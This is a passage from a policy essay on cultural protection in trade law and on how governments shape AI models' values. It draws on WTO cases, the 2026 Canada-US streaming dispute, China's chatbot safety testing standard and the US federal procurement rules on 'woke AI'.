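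Human ratings don't neatly separate language from values either. One of Iceland's volunteers might prefer an answer because it used the right case endings, or because it gave advice that an Icelander would give. OpenAI wanted the volunteers to improve the model's knowledge of Icelandic culture as well as its grammar. But 40 volunteers are a small group, and people who volunteer to correct a chatbot may not think like other Icelanders.

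Quebec's advisers have faced a similar problem with culture. The discoverability law protects works originally created in French, and the government still has to define which works qualify. Beaudoin and colleagues argue that language alone is a poor test now that AI can translate a work, dub it and generate the accent. They would also consider where the creators come from, where they made the work and how closely it is tied to French-speaking culture. For a language model, the first two of these would result in a rule of origin like South Korea's.

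## Trade exceptions for culture and their price

Rules that favour national songs, films or software usually treat foreign ones worse, and trade agreements consist largely of promises not to discriminate in this way. The central promise is national treatment, which requires a government to treat foreign products that have entered the country no worse than similar domestic ones. A state that wants to keep its quotas and levies therefore needs a cultural exception, or has to avoid making the promise for culture. Its trading partners may ask for something in return.

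### How trade agreements treat culture

The oldest exception covers only cinemas. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries negotiated in 1947, governs trade in goods. Its Article IV lets a government reserve a minimum share of each cinema's screen time for national films, measured over at least a year. Except under some older arrangements, the government may not divide the remaining time among foreign suppliers, for instance by giving British films a larger share than American ones. The article doesn't mention television, which few people owned in 1947. When the United States objected to Europe's television quota in 1989, the European Community replied that the GATT did not apply because broadcasts were services.

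The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) came out of the talks that ended in December 1993 and led to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the GATS, a country promises market access and national treatment only in the sectors it lists. The European Community listed no commitments for audiovisual services, which let it keep its film and television policies. It also took exemptions from the rule that a country must treat all its trading partners alike, so that its members could keep making co-production treaties with countries of their choice. People often call this result "the cultural exception", although the agreement has no clause of that name. Europe's trading partners can ask it for audiovisual commitments in every later round of talks.

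Canada's 1988 trade agreement with the United States exempted "cultural industries", which it defined as publishing, film and video, recorded and printed music, and broadcasting. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, keeps the exemption in Article 32.6. According to the Congressional Research Service, Canada may adopt a cultural measure that would otherwise break the agreement, but the other parties may respond with "a measure of equivalent commercial effect". Canada can then dispute the response.

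The agreement has no formula for "equivalent" retaliation, so it is open to argument whether to count the tariffs collected or the exports lost. One American industry group put the cost of Canada's streaming payments at US$7 billion over five years, or $1.4 billion a year. A 50% tariff on $2.8 billion of Canadian goods would collect the same amount if trade stayed the same. If the tariff halved that trade, it would collect $0.7 billion, and Canadian exporters would lose $1.4 billion in sales.

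### Why protection failed at the WTO

In 1993 the American publisher of *Sports Illustrated* began selling a Canadian edition with mostly American articles and Canadian advertisements. The publisher avoided Canada's ban on importing such magazines by sending the pages electronically to a printer in Canada. Canadian publishers feared losing their advertisers to a competitor that had already paid for its articles in the United States. In 1995 Canada taxed the advertisements in these editions at 80% of their value.

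The United States took the case to the WTO, where the North American exemption didn't apply. Canada argued that the tax fell on advertising, a service for which it had made no GATS commitments. In 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the argument. It held that a magazine was a good, even though it contained advertising services, and that the GATT applied to it. Foreign editions competed with Canadian magazines, and the tax protected the Canadian ones. The Appellate Body also ruled against cheap postage for Canadian magazines. The GATT allows subsidies to domestic producers, but the government had paid the post office instead of the publishers.

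Canada then tried to stop foreign magazines from selling advertisements aimed at Canadians, and the United States threatened to retaliate against other goods, including steel. In a 1999 settlement, Canada agreed to let foreign magazines sell up to 18% of their advertising space to Canadian advertisers after a transition period. It also set up a fund for Canadian magazines. The fund was much easier to defend than the earlier tax because the money came from Canadian taxpayers instead of foreign publishers.

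China lost for a different reason. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to let all companies import most goods, but it kept reserving imports of films, books and recordings for state-approved firms, most of them state-owned. It argued that these firms protected public morals by checking the content. In December 2009 the Appellate Body accepted that China could use this defence and did not question its right to censor. But it found that China hadn't shown why importers had to do the checking, since the government could review the content itself. China also cited a UNESCO convention on cultural diversity, but this didn't change the outcome.

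In the same case, China argued that its promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered discs but not music sent over the internet. The Appellate Body ruled that it covered both. By the same reasoning, a country that opened its market for computer services in the 1990s might find that it has opened its market for chatbots too.

Both losing governments had chosen measures that shut out or burdened foreign companies when less restrictive ones were available. The United States kept bargaining after it won. In 2012 China agreed to admit 34 foreign films a year on revenue-sharing terms, up from 20, and to give the studios a larger share of ticket sales.

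A WTO ruling now constrains governments less than it did in 1997 or 2009. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case unresolved, unless it has agreed to another procedure. Outcomes therefore depend more on what trading partners can threaten or offer.

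### Canada's streaming payments and the 2026 trade talks

The Canadian payments at the centre of the 2026 dispute had never reached producers. In 2024 the CRTC told streaming services with more than C$25 million in yearly Canadian revenue to contribute at least 5% of that revenue to Canadian content. The companies sued, and the Federal Court of Appeal partly suspended the payments until it decided the case.

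On 21 May 2026 the CRTC raised the contribution for large streaming services to 15%. On 3 June the culture minister, Marc Miller, announced that the government would tell the regulator to back down and would provide C$600 million a year itself. The streamers' American trade association and the US ambassador had objected to the policy (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions*). When Prime Minister Mark Carney was asked whether this was another concession to the United States, he said that the government was looking at how much the policy would cost Canadians.

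The trade lawyer Barry Appleton (2026) writes in *They Already Had Almost Everything* that a July letter from the Department of Justice to the court showed that the government intended to drop the original 5% as well. On 18 August the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, announced that a coming deal would include "digital trade alignment", a phrase that neither government explained. The talks collapsed late on the evening of 21 August, and American tariffs of 50% on a range of Canadian goods took effect just after midnight.

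Carney blamed the collapse partly on culture. He said that the United States had pressed Canada to change its position on discoverability rules and had complained about French-language labels (Karadeglija, *Canadian culture, French are fundamental rights*, 2026). Greer called the story about French a "funny fake story" and said that the problem was the payments. He later told CBC News that his negotiators had asked about the federal streaming law and Bill 109, Quebec's discoverability law, but that neither was a dealbreaker (Barrie 360, *U.S. confirms language, culture protections won't be subject to trade actions*, 2026).

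Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, supports Carney's account. She told the CBC that the Americans were still asking Canada to remove the discoverability provisions at the final session on Friday night. Each side had reasons to favor its own version, since defending French is popular in Quebec and attacking it would make a deal harder to sell there. But Greer also confirms that discoverability came up, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much it mattered.

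Appleton argues that the payments can't have caused the talks to fail, because Canada had already given them up in June. However, the government had only announced its plan to do so and had not yet formally instructed the CRTC. American negotiators could reasonably have wanted the concession in a binding text.

The tariffs were about more than cultural policy. The United States imposed them under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which lets a president put extra duties on countries found to discriminate against American commerce. Percival (2026), in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*, lists alcohol, dairy products and vehicles among the official complaints. Steel, cars and lumber also account for far more money and jobs than streaming. Appleton, who thinks the digital demands deserve more attention, agrees that goods were the larger part of the negotiation and that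 no single issue ended it.

Carney also complained that the proposed terms cut tariffs on cars but not on trucks, and restricted Canada's freedom to make trade agreements with other countries. Charette said it was unclear whether the Americans wanted to be consulted on such agreements, to approve them or to have a veto. Kapelos and Ha (2026), in *Trump official who derailed trade talks is now reviving them*, attribute the breakdown to last-minute demands by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Culture was probably a real obstacle, but it is impossible to tell how much of the 50% Canada would have avoided by giving way on it.

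### From the collapse to December

Within a week, Canada's trade minister, Dominic LeBlanc, said the United States had confirmed that it would not take trade action against Canada's protections for language and culture. The tariffs stayed in place, and in September Canada put retaliatory tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods. The United States then banned imports of some Canadian products, including alcoholic drinks and motorcycles.

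The end of the talks did not revive the payments. Streaming services made no new transfers by the 31 August deadline (Legree, *Streamers refuse to make scheduled 'Cancon' payments under Online Streaming Act*, 2026). A court filing in September confirmed that the government still planned to eliminate the payments (Legree, *'Nothing further to report'*, 2026).

The public money was less certain than the June announcement had suggested, because the budget provides C$600 million for a single year, ending in March 2027. Michael Geist (2026), a law professor in Ottawa, calculates in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* that this is more than double what the CRTC had expected from the 5% payments. He also notes that C$91.5 million of it goes to funds for broadcast news, which the streamers had been fighting in court.

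Ministers have not publicly agreed on what comes next. On 9 November, Miller insisted that streaming companies would eventually have to pay their fair share but wouldn't say when, as Van Dyk (2026) reports in *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay*. The next day, when asked about the streaming payments, Carney said a tax on big technology companies wasn't necessary. His office then declined to clarify whether he had ruled out the payments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government won't clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026).

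At the start of December, the two countries were negotiating again. Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary deal around the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Carney expected any deal to remove the Section 338 tariffs entirely. President Trump had threatened to double the tariff on Canadian vehicles to 50% on 1 January. In CP24's *Charette says interim deal with U.S. deal possible after midterm defeats* (2026), Charette concedes that a full return to free trade may not be possible.

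### Whether the exemption permits retaliation

Steve Verheul, who helped negotiate the USMCA for Canada, thinks the agreement's cultural exemption has limits because the United States may retaliate automatically when Canada uses it. Karadeglija (2026) reports his view in *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks*.

The Canadian government, however, maintains that the streaming law is consistent with its trade obligations. Article 32.6 allows retaliation only against a measure that would have broken the agreement without the exemption. If Canada is right, it doesn't need the exemption, and the United States has no right to retaliate under that article.

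The legal question is whether the law discriminates. Some members of Congress say it imposes costs largely on American companies while exempting Canadian competitors. Canada can reply that its own radio and television stations already have to support Canadian content and that the law extends similar duties to online services. Both arguments are plausible. Verheul notes that it is hard to write a neutral rule for large digital companies when so many of them are American. A revenue threshold can apply to every company on paper and still affect mainly Netflix, Amazon and Disney.

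Verheul is probably right that Canada couldn't rely on the exemption to prevent retaliation, but "automatically" is too strong, because Canada could contest both the breach and the size of the response. Those rights gave Canada little protection in August, because they apply only to retaliation under the USMCA, and the United States acted under its own tariff law. The new duties had no general exemption for goods that met the USMCA's requirements.

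### Money given up, visibility kept

In *Culture Off the Table*, Geist (2026) argues that Canada's government was willing to cut mandatory payments for culture and news but not to give up its power over how services distribute and promote culture. It had also cancelled a tax on large digital companies in June 2025, days after Trump threatened to suspend trade talks. Charette made the same distinction, saying that Canada was prepared to look at the streamers' financial obligations but would never compromise on measures protecting French.

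Canada could hold out on visibility relatively easily, however. The CRTC had announced in May that streaming services would have to make Canadian and Indigenous content visible, but left the details for later. Canada was defending a power to make rules, and no streaming service had yet had to change its home screen. Giving up the payments was also easier than it looked, since the court had held up much of the money. A better test will come when the CRTC writes a discoverability rule that causes an American company to lose subscribers.

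Canada's defence of French also has limits at home. Geist expects opponents to challenge Quebec's Bill 109 in court if it takes effect, because broadcasting is a federal responsibility. In *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S.* (Geist, 2026), he predicts that the federal government will support the challenge. Ottawa could then join Washington in opposing the law, though for constitutional rather than commercial reasons.

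Other countries do not always give up money to keep visibility. South Korea gave up some visibility for its films when it halved its cinema quota before trade talks with the United States. Canada has probably held firm in large part because a prime minister who traded away protections for French would lose votes in Quebec.

The magazine and streaming cases both fit a narrower pattern, in which Canada dropped a charge on foreign companies and replaced it with public money. Foreign companies have little reason to fight a subsidy that Canadian taxpayers fund. Meredith Lilly, a trade specialist at Carleton University, expects a deal along these lines. Karadeglija quotes her forecast that it would keep "mandatory payments off" and leave Canada's discoverability rules in place.

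### UNESCO's convention and a protocol on AI

UNESCO's members adopted the Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions in 2005 by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. It affirms a state's right to support its own culture, including with subsidies and measures that reserve space for national work. More than 150 parties have joined, but the United States, the largest exporter of films and chatbots, has not, so it has no duties under the convention.

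Even among its parties, the convention has little force against trade law. Under Article 20, they are to take it into account when they interpret other treaties, but nothing in it modifies their rights and obligations under those treaties. Disputes about the convention can go to a conciliation commission, whose proposal the parties have to consider in good faith but don't have to accept. WTO members, by contrast, agreed to a system in which the winner of a case could impose trade sanctions.

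Supporters of the convention now want a protocol, an additional treaty, on the digital environment and AI. The parties took up the idea at their conference in June 2025. In February 2026 the convention's committee, a smaller group of states that prepares the conference's work, recommended moving ahead. The conference normally meets every two years, so its next regular session is in 2027. If it agrees, governments would still have to negotiate, adopt and ratify a text, and the protocol would bind only the states that ratified it.

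Negotiators would also have to decide what the protocol covers. The convention defines cultural expressions as the result of human creativity by individuals, groups or societies. A novel in Wolof clearly qualifies, but a chatbot's answer about how to arrange a Senegalese wedding may not, even though it could influence more people than the novel. A protocol that concentrated on making human work visible to users of AI services would fit the existing convention best. A right to regulate a model's judgements would go much further, and governments with different views on free speech would find it harder to agree on.

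A protocol could still be useful without overriding trade law. A government could cite it when refusing to make commitments on AI in new trade agreements, much as Europe refused to make them on films in 1993. Shared wording would also help smaller countries refuse together. Eric Miller, a consultant whom Karadeglija quotes, notes that Netflix earns more than half its revenue outside the United States, so coordinated rules in several markets would be costly for it to fight.

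### A cultural exception for models

If AI follows the same course, states that favour national models will seek an exception for them, and the exporting country will try to make those states give something up in return. The existing exceptions fit AI badly. The one for cinema films doesn't cover chatbots, and the USMCA's list of cultural industries doesn't mention AI. In the GATS, Europe made commitments on computer services but not on audiovisual services, and a trade partner could argue that a chatbot is a computer service.

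Policies that conflict with the USMCA's chapter on digital trade would need an exception. The chapter requires each country to treat foreign digital products, including computer programs, no worse than similar products from elsewhere. It also restricts demands for a program's source code.

| What Canada might do | Likely position under the chapter |
|---|---|
| Give a Canadian developer a grant | Permitted, because the equal-treatment rule does not apply to subsidies |
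| Buy a Canadian model for government offices | Outside the chapter, although other agreements cover some public purchases |
| Require new phones to open with a Canadian model | Probably a breach, unless an exception applies |
| Demand a foreign model's source code before allowing its sale | Generally forbidden, although a regulator may obtain code for a specific investigation |

Grants and public computing power, the policies governments have used most so far, therefore need no cultural exception. This may explain why governments have not yet made an exception for AI models a prominent demand in trade talks. The UNESCO proposal comes closest to such a demand, and it may produce no binding text for years. The first half of the prediction has only weak support.

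There is better evidence that exporters will make countries give something up for favouring local AI. In October Verheul said the real dispute with the United States was over "the sovereign cloud issue", control over data, and Canada's streaming and news laws. Collins (2026), in *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*, reports that an industry group representing Amazon, Alphabet and Apple has asked the White House to press for an end to policies that favour Canadian technology companies. A national model that the government prefers to ChatGPT or Gemini would be an obvious target for this pressure.

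Some recent American trade agreements already contain relevant promises. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes on American companies. It also promised not to make American cloud and social media companies pay into a domestic fund, a requirement similar to the payment that Canada dropped. Malaysia must also consult the United States before entering a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement would endanger essential American interests. A similar obligation worried Canada's negotiators in August.

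In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea made a broader promise not to discriminate against American companies in its laws and policies on digital services. Its plan for a free public chatbot with 50% domestic models could test that promise. Korea can answer that it is funding a public service without restricting private ones, since people can still use ChatGPT.

These terms concern money, data and equal treatment for companies, and they don't forbid a country from wanting different answers from a model. The United States is also trying to make American AI more attractive to buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered an American AI exports programme, which offers federal support to groups of companies that sell complete packages abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The order's stated aim is for other countries to adopt American standards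 and approaches to governing AI as well as American products. A government that accepts a package may get better AI sooner than it could build its own, but it becomes more dependent on the supplier.

An exporter's losses depend more on who supplies the model than on how its answers are tuned. OpenAI loses the contract if a country requires a domestic developer, but if the country asks for answers that suit local law and customs, OpenAI can win the contract and charge for the extra work, as its arrangement with the United Arab Emirates suggests. American companies should therefore object much more strongly to requirements for a domestic developer than to value tuning that they can do themselves.

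The Chinese case at the WTO supports the same conclusion. A government that defended a ban on foreign chatbots as a protection of public morals would have to explain why it couldn't test their answers instead. Testing a model's values is harder than checking its origin, but trade law gives governments an incentive to try. A government that cares mainly about a model's answers may do best to let the foreign company in and tell it what to change.

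## How governments press their values on foreign and domestic models

A government can change a foreign product by setting conditions for its entry, as China did with Hollywood films. Under China's revenue-sharing quota, a studio usually gets 25% of ticket sales, and censors must approve each film. In 2018 China moved control of cinema to the Communist Party's propaganda department, according to *Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing* (2020), a report by the anti-censorship writers' organisation PEN America.

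### What Hollywood changed for China

The studio MGM shot its 2012 remake of *Red Dawn*, a film about an invasion of the United States, with Chinese invaders. Chinese newspapers attacked the film before its release, and distributors worried that it would hurt their other business in China. MGM then reportedly spent less than $1 million digitally changing flags and insignia and editing dialogue to make the invaders North Korean, and American audiences saw the altered version too.

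The evidence on *Top Gun: Maverick* is less clear. In a 2019 trailer, the hero's jacket was missing the Japanese and Taiwanese flags it had in the original film. Fortune (2022) reported that the producers hadn't explained the change and that observers could only guess it was meant to please Chinese censors. The Chinese company Tencent had planned to invest in the film but reportedly backed out in 2019. The flags were back in the finished film, but CNA (2022), an American research organisation, finds it unclear whether Paramount decided to restore them before or after Tencent left. The film earned nearly $1.5 billion without a Chinese release.

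Studios have also made separate versions for China. The Chinese cut of *Iron Man 3* (2013) has about four extra minutes with Chinese actors. PEN America is most worried about changes to the version released worldwide. It asks studios to promise that Chinese censorship won't affect that version, and to publish requests for cuts from any government.

It is hard to tell how common such changes were, because PEN America relies on examples and interviews, and self-censorship often leaves no trace. In *Can Emerging Markets Tilt Global Product Design?*, Hermosilla, Gutiérrez-Navratil and Prieto-Rodríguez (2017) call extra footage for China and storylines that praise the country "reportedly rare". They looked for a subtler change in about 3,300 films. In 2012 China began admitting more foreign films, which mattered far more to makers of expensive 3D action films than to makers of cheap comedies.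 Among the tenth of films most exposed to the new policy, the casting of pale-skinned stars rose by about 8%. They chose skin colour because Chinese audiences tend to prefer pale skin and censors weren't known to care about it, so the result shows studios adapting to viewers rather than to the government.

After 2012, studios also put more money into sequels, remakes and science fiction and less into comedies and R-rated films, according to a paper summarised by the Atlanta Fed (2022). Censorship may have contributed, but comedies also tend to do worse abroad, partly because jokes can be hard to translate. Access to the Chinese market therefore probably affected many more films than direct political edits did.

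China's influence over studios depended on how much they could earn there. In April 2025 it announced a cut in American film imports after the United States raised tariffs (Xinhua, *China to cut US film imports amid tariff hikes*, 2025). Reuters' *Beijing strikes back, limits Hollywood films* reports that analysts expected little financial damage because Hollywood's earnings in China had already fallen. New American films soon opened in China, which suggested that it was holding off on the cut, but the South China Morning Post (2025) reported that Chinese audiences were turning to domestic films anyway.

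### When a supplier adapts

A supplier has good reason to adapt its product for a country when the revenue it expects there is greater than the cost of the change plus any sales the change loses elsewhere. Suppose a studio can edit a film for $1 million and receives 25% of ticket sales abroad. If the film would sell $100 million in tickets in China, the studio would receive $25 million, so the edit is profitable if it reduces the studio's revenue elsewhere by less than $24 million. In a country where the film would sell only $2 million in tickets, the studio would receive $500,000 and would do better to skip that market.

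This is one reason small countries seldom got Hollywood to change anything. They may do better with AI, because a company can add an instruction or a filter for one country at little cost, and users elsewhere never see it. But a film needs editing only once, while a chatbot has to be tested again whenever the developer updates it, and users can keep looking for questions the testers missed.

Internet companies have responded to such demands in different ways. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, while Microsoft kept a censored version of Bing in China. The film precedent suggests that suppliers often adapt, but some have left.

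### China's test for "core socialist values"

China requires many chatbots to pass a check, much like licensing, before they reach the public. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and explain their training data to inspectors on request. Regulators can issue warnings and, in serious cases, suspend a service. The rules don't apply to a company or university that uses AI without offering it to the public.

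The official list of core socialist values has twelve entries, including harmony, democracy and patriotism. It would be hard to score a chatbot for harmony, and the technical standard that supports the rules turns the values into a list of forbidden content instead. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists eight kinds of forbidden content, such as incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, separatism, pornography and false information. It also lists 23 other risks, which cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individuals and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

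Testing starts with the training data. A developer has to sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

The developer then needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and has to update it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of every risk. The standard applies this pass rate to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a developer can't pass by adding a filter to a model that fails, and will usually have to change the model itself through post-training.

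A model could reach 90% by refusing every question, so the standard tests refusals separately. It uses two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions a model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. Under a February 2024 version of the rules, a model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second. A chatbot therefore has to discuss China's system of government without producing anything on the forbidden list.

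The 90% rule applies to all the risks together, so a model can pass while failing every question on some subjects. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each kind of forbidden political content. If a bank of 2,000 questions has exactly 50 each on subversion, national security and separatism, those three subjects make up 7.5% of it. A model could give a forbidden answer to all 150, pass the rest and still score about 92.5%. A regulator would be unlikely to tolerate such a model, so the pass rate probably matters less than officials' own judgement.

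Developers also have a lot of influence over the test. They build their own question banks under the standard, which Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft. In a note on CSET's translation, the editors call it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. Still, researchers have measured a political slant in Chinese models, so the system as a whole seems to have some effect.

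The Chinese standard also weakens the argument that states will certify a model's origin because values are too hard to audit. A government can test for values if it defines them as a list of things a model must not say, such as calls for Taiwan's independence, and doesn't have to persuade anyone that the list is fair. This works much less well for positive values, because a test for forbidden content can't tell whether a chatbot's advice about caring for a grandmother fits Chinese values.

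American chatbot companies have mostly not followed Hollywood's example in China. The 2023 rules let regulators use "technical measures" against foreign services that don't comply, and China already blocks ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off access to its models from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went further and barred companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. Apple, however, chose to work with a Chinese company. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. This lets Apple keep selling phones there without getting an American model through the Chinese tests.

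### Ideological terms in American federal contracts

The United States government has set ideological conditions on the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It cites examples of what it calls ideological bias, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" forbids it from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

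The order applies to federal purchases, and its introduction states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask for more detail, such as how post-training affects the model's answers or how the model scored on bias tests.

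The American system therefore relies mainly on disclosure. It has no national question bank or pass rate, and under the order, officials should avoid demanding a model's parameters where practicable. This costs vendors much less than the Chinese test. But an agency could receive all the documents and still not know how the model answers questions about immigration.

The neutrality principle is also hard to enforce because it concerns intentions. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model that picked up a political slant from its training text might comply, because nobody put it there on purpose. A developer that used post-training to correct the slant could come under more suspicion, even if the correction made the model more balanced.

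The two principles can also conflict. The order lists "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Suppose an official asks whether employers treat applicants differently by race. Many of the studies that sent employers matching applications under different names found discrimination. A truthful answer should include those results, but a supervisor might see including them as promoting the concept.

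Defenders of the order can reply that a government, like any customer, may choose what it buys and has good reason to keep partisan software out of its offices. France's Constitutional Council made a similar distinction when it let the state impose official vocabulary on public bodies but not on private speakers. The reply is weaker if the government's terms also affect the model other customers get. A vendor can build a separate model for the government, as studios sometimes made separate versions of films for China, but changing its one main model may be cheaper.

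In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1. Companies that charge so little must expect other benefits, such as later contracts and good relations with officials, so the government probably has more influence over them than its spending suggests.

### Blocking, ownership and data

A government doesn't need an AI law to threaten to block a service. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on dozens of posts by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after Grok insulted President Erdoğan in replies on X. Officials could check compliance by seeing whether the posts had disappeared, but removing posts doesn't stop a model from writing similar ones.

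Blocking a whole service puts more pressure on the supplier. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy information and an age check. Although that dispute was about privacy, and several later blocks were about harms such as sexual deepfakes, these cases show that a company may change a chatbot quickly to get back into a single country.

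Such controls can meet strong objections, as India's attempt at licensing did. In February 2024 Google's Gemini told a user that experts had described some of Prime Minister Modi's policies as fascist. On 1 March the government told platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models. Start-ups and investors protested, and the government dropped the requirement two weeks later.

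Ownership gives a state influence in private. PEN America argues that Chinese investors in Hollywood could win concessions on a film's content, and that joint productions let officials act almost as partners. The closest case in AI is in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI is working with G42, a company chaired by the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an investment firm backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. In February OpenAI's chief executive was seeking another $50 billion, and Abu Dhabi was a possible source. No report shows that the investors asked for anything in return. The weakness of ownership as a public policy is that outsiders can't check what the state asked for or whether it got it.

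Governments can reward developers with access to national data, as Russia's 2026 law does alongside its rules on "traditional" values. A ministry can withhold data from a developer that refuses its terms, but it loses much of this influence once the developer has trained a model on the data. A model built on a foreign one, as one of Yandex's is, can also retain foreign judgements. Russia plans to try to bypass models' safeguards, which would reveal these judgements better than checking the developer's nationality.

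Users can avoid all of these controls by running an open model on their own computers. Albergotti expects this to get easier as capable models become small enough for phones, and suggests that dissidents could pass around versions that generate criticism of their rulers. But most people won't go to that trouble for help with a spreadsheet, so a government can still influence most conversations through the services people find convenient.

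### What developers agree to change

OpenAI has built a business around national demands. It launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to help governments build data centres and offer their citizens localised versions of ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that the company presented the programme as a way to spread democratic rather than authoritarian values. OpenAI aimed for 10 projects with countries or regions in the first phase. One pilot adapts ChatGPT for students in Estonia, using the local curriculum and teaching methods.

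Under its localisation policy of February 2026, OpenAI won't let governments use its models for mass surveillance, persecution or keeping people out of civic life. It also promises not to change the substance or balance of facts in products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. If the law forces it to leave something out of these products, it must tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. It will also mark anything it adds.

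This is close to the disclosure PEN America wanted from film studios, but goes further in that the notice appears in the answer itself. If a user in a country that bans "promoting" homosexuality asks about gay rights, they might learn that the law forbids an answer, and would then know to look elsewhere. But disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem, because an answer that leaves out every criticism of a king still has a different balance of facts, even with a notice at the bottom.

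Filtering is also easier to disclose than post-training. A filter that removes a paragraph can trigger a notice. If post-training makes thousands of a model's answers slightly more favorable to the monarchy, there is no removed paragraph to report, and even OpenAI may not be able to identify which answers changed.

The Emirati project will test the policy. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the tuned version is for the country's government, while the public will still get the global ChatGPT, with restrictions where Emirati law requires them. As of February, the companies were still working out the details, and the anonymous remark about following the monarchy's political line describes a hope rather than a finished product. But a version that a government runs for its own staff may not count as a consumer product, so OpenAI's promises about balance and disclosure may not cover it. The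 limits on persecution and surveillance wouldn't stop it from praising the monarchy.

Other suppliers leave more decisions to the customer. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia promotes open models and software that governments can use to build models reflecting their own languages and cultures. According to CSET, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI sells foreign governments what it calls "sovereign LLM infrastructure", which runs Chinese models on the customer's own machines. Once a government has a model's weights, it can train the model to say almost anything, and a published list of limits does little to prevent this.

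American cloud companies have also adapted, although their changes concern control of data. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and Amazon expanded their "sovereign" services to keep their access to foreign markets, even though these services cost more and are harder to run. The companies stayed because they expected their earnings to cover the cost, as studios did in China.

### Adjusted versions before national ones

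These incentives suggest that most states will get adjusted versions of foreign models before they get competitive models of their own. Adjusting a model costs a small fraction of what it takes to train a leading one, and suppliers can profit from it. A country can always train a model that few people want, so "competitive" here means good enough that many citizens would choose it over a leading foreign chatbot.

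There is strong evidence that countries make their own versions of foreign models from open weights. Most national projects that name a base model started with a foreign one, and Meinhardt and colleagues find that most smaller companies selling sovereign AI also build on foreign models. This can work well. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bulgaria's BgGPT, which was built from an open Google model, beat ChatGPT and Llama in some cases in a December 2024 test on Bulgarian school exams.

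There is much less evidence that foreign suppliers tune versions to a country's values. OpenAI has named Estonia, where the changes concern schooling, and reporters have described an unfinished Emirati version. Even if all 10 projects in OpenAI's first phase included a tuned model, well over 150 countries would have none. Most states so far have the ordinary global ChatGPT, perhaps with some topics restricted by law. The forecast may therefore be right about the order of events but wrong that most states will get a version with adjusted values.

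Some countries have started with domestic models. The United Arab Emirates released its own model, Falcon, in 2023, and the largest version was for a time among the best open models. Falcon didn't stay competitive, and the country is now working with OpenAI, so the case fits the forecast only under the strict definition. France has Mistral, a domestic developer whose models other countries adapt, and it didn't need a French version of ChatGPT first. About a third of national model projects also train from scratch, although few of the resulting models would meet the definition.

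China is the clearest exception. It had the most influence over Hollywood, but it developed competitive models of its own and never got a Chinese version of ChatGPT. The size of its market explains both results. A large market gives foreign suppliers a reason to adapt, but it also gives domestic companies enough customers to fund an alternative, and China kept foreign chatbots out while its companies built one. In very small countries, a supplier earns too little to do much more than translate. Supplier-made versions with adjusted values are therefore most likely in countries such as the Emirates, which can pay well for a tuned model but have too few people to support a leading developer.

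## Whether national models hold national values

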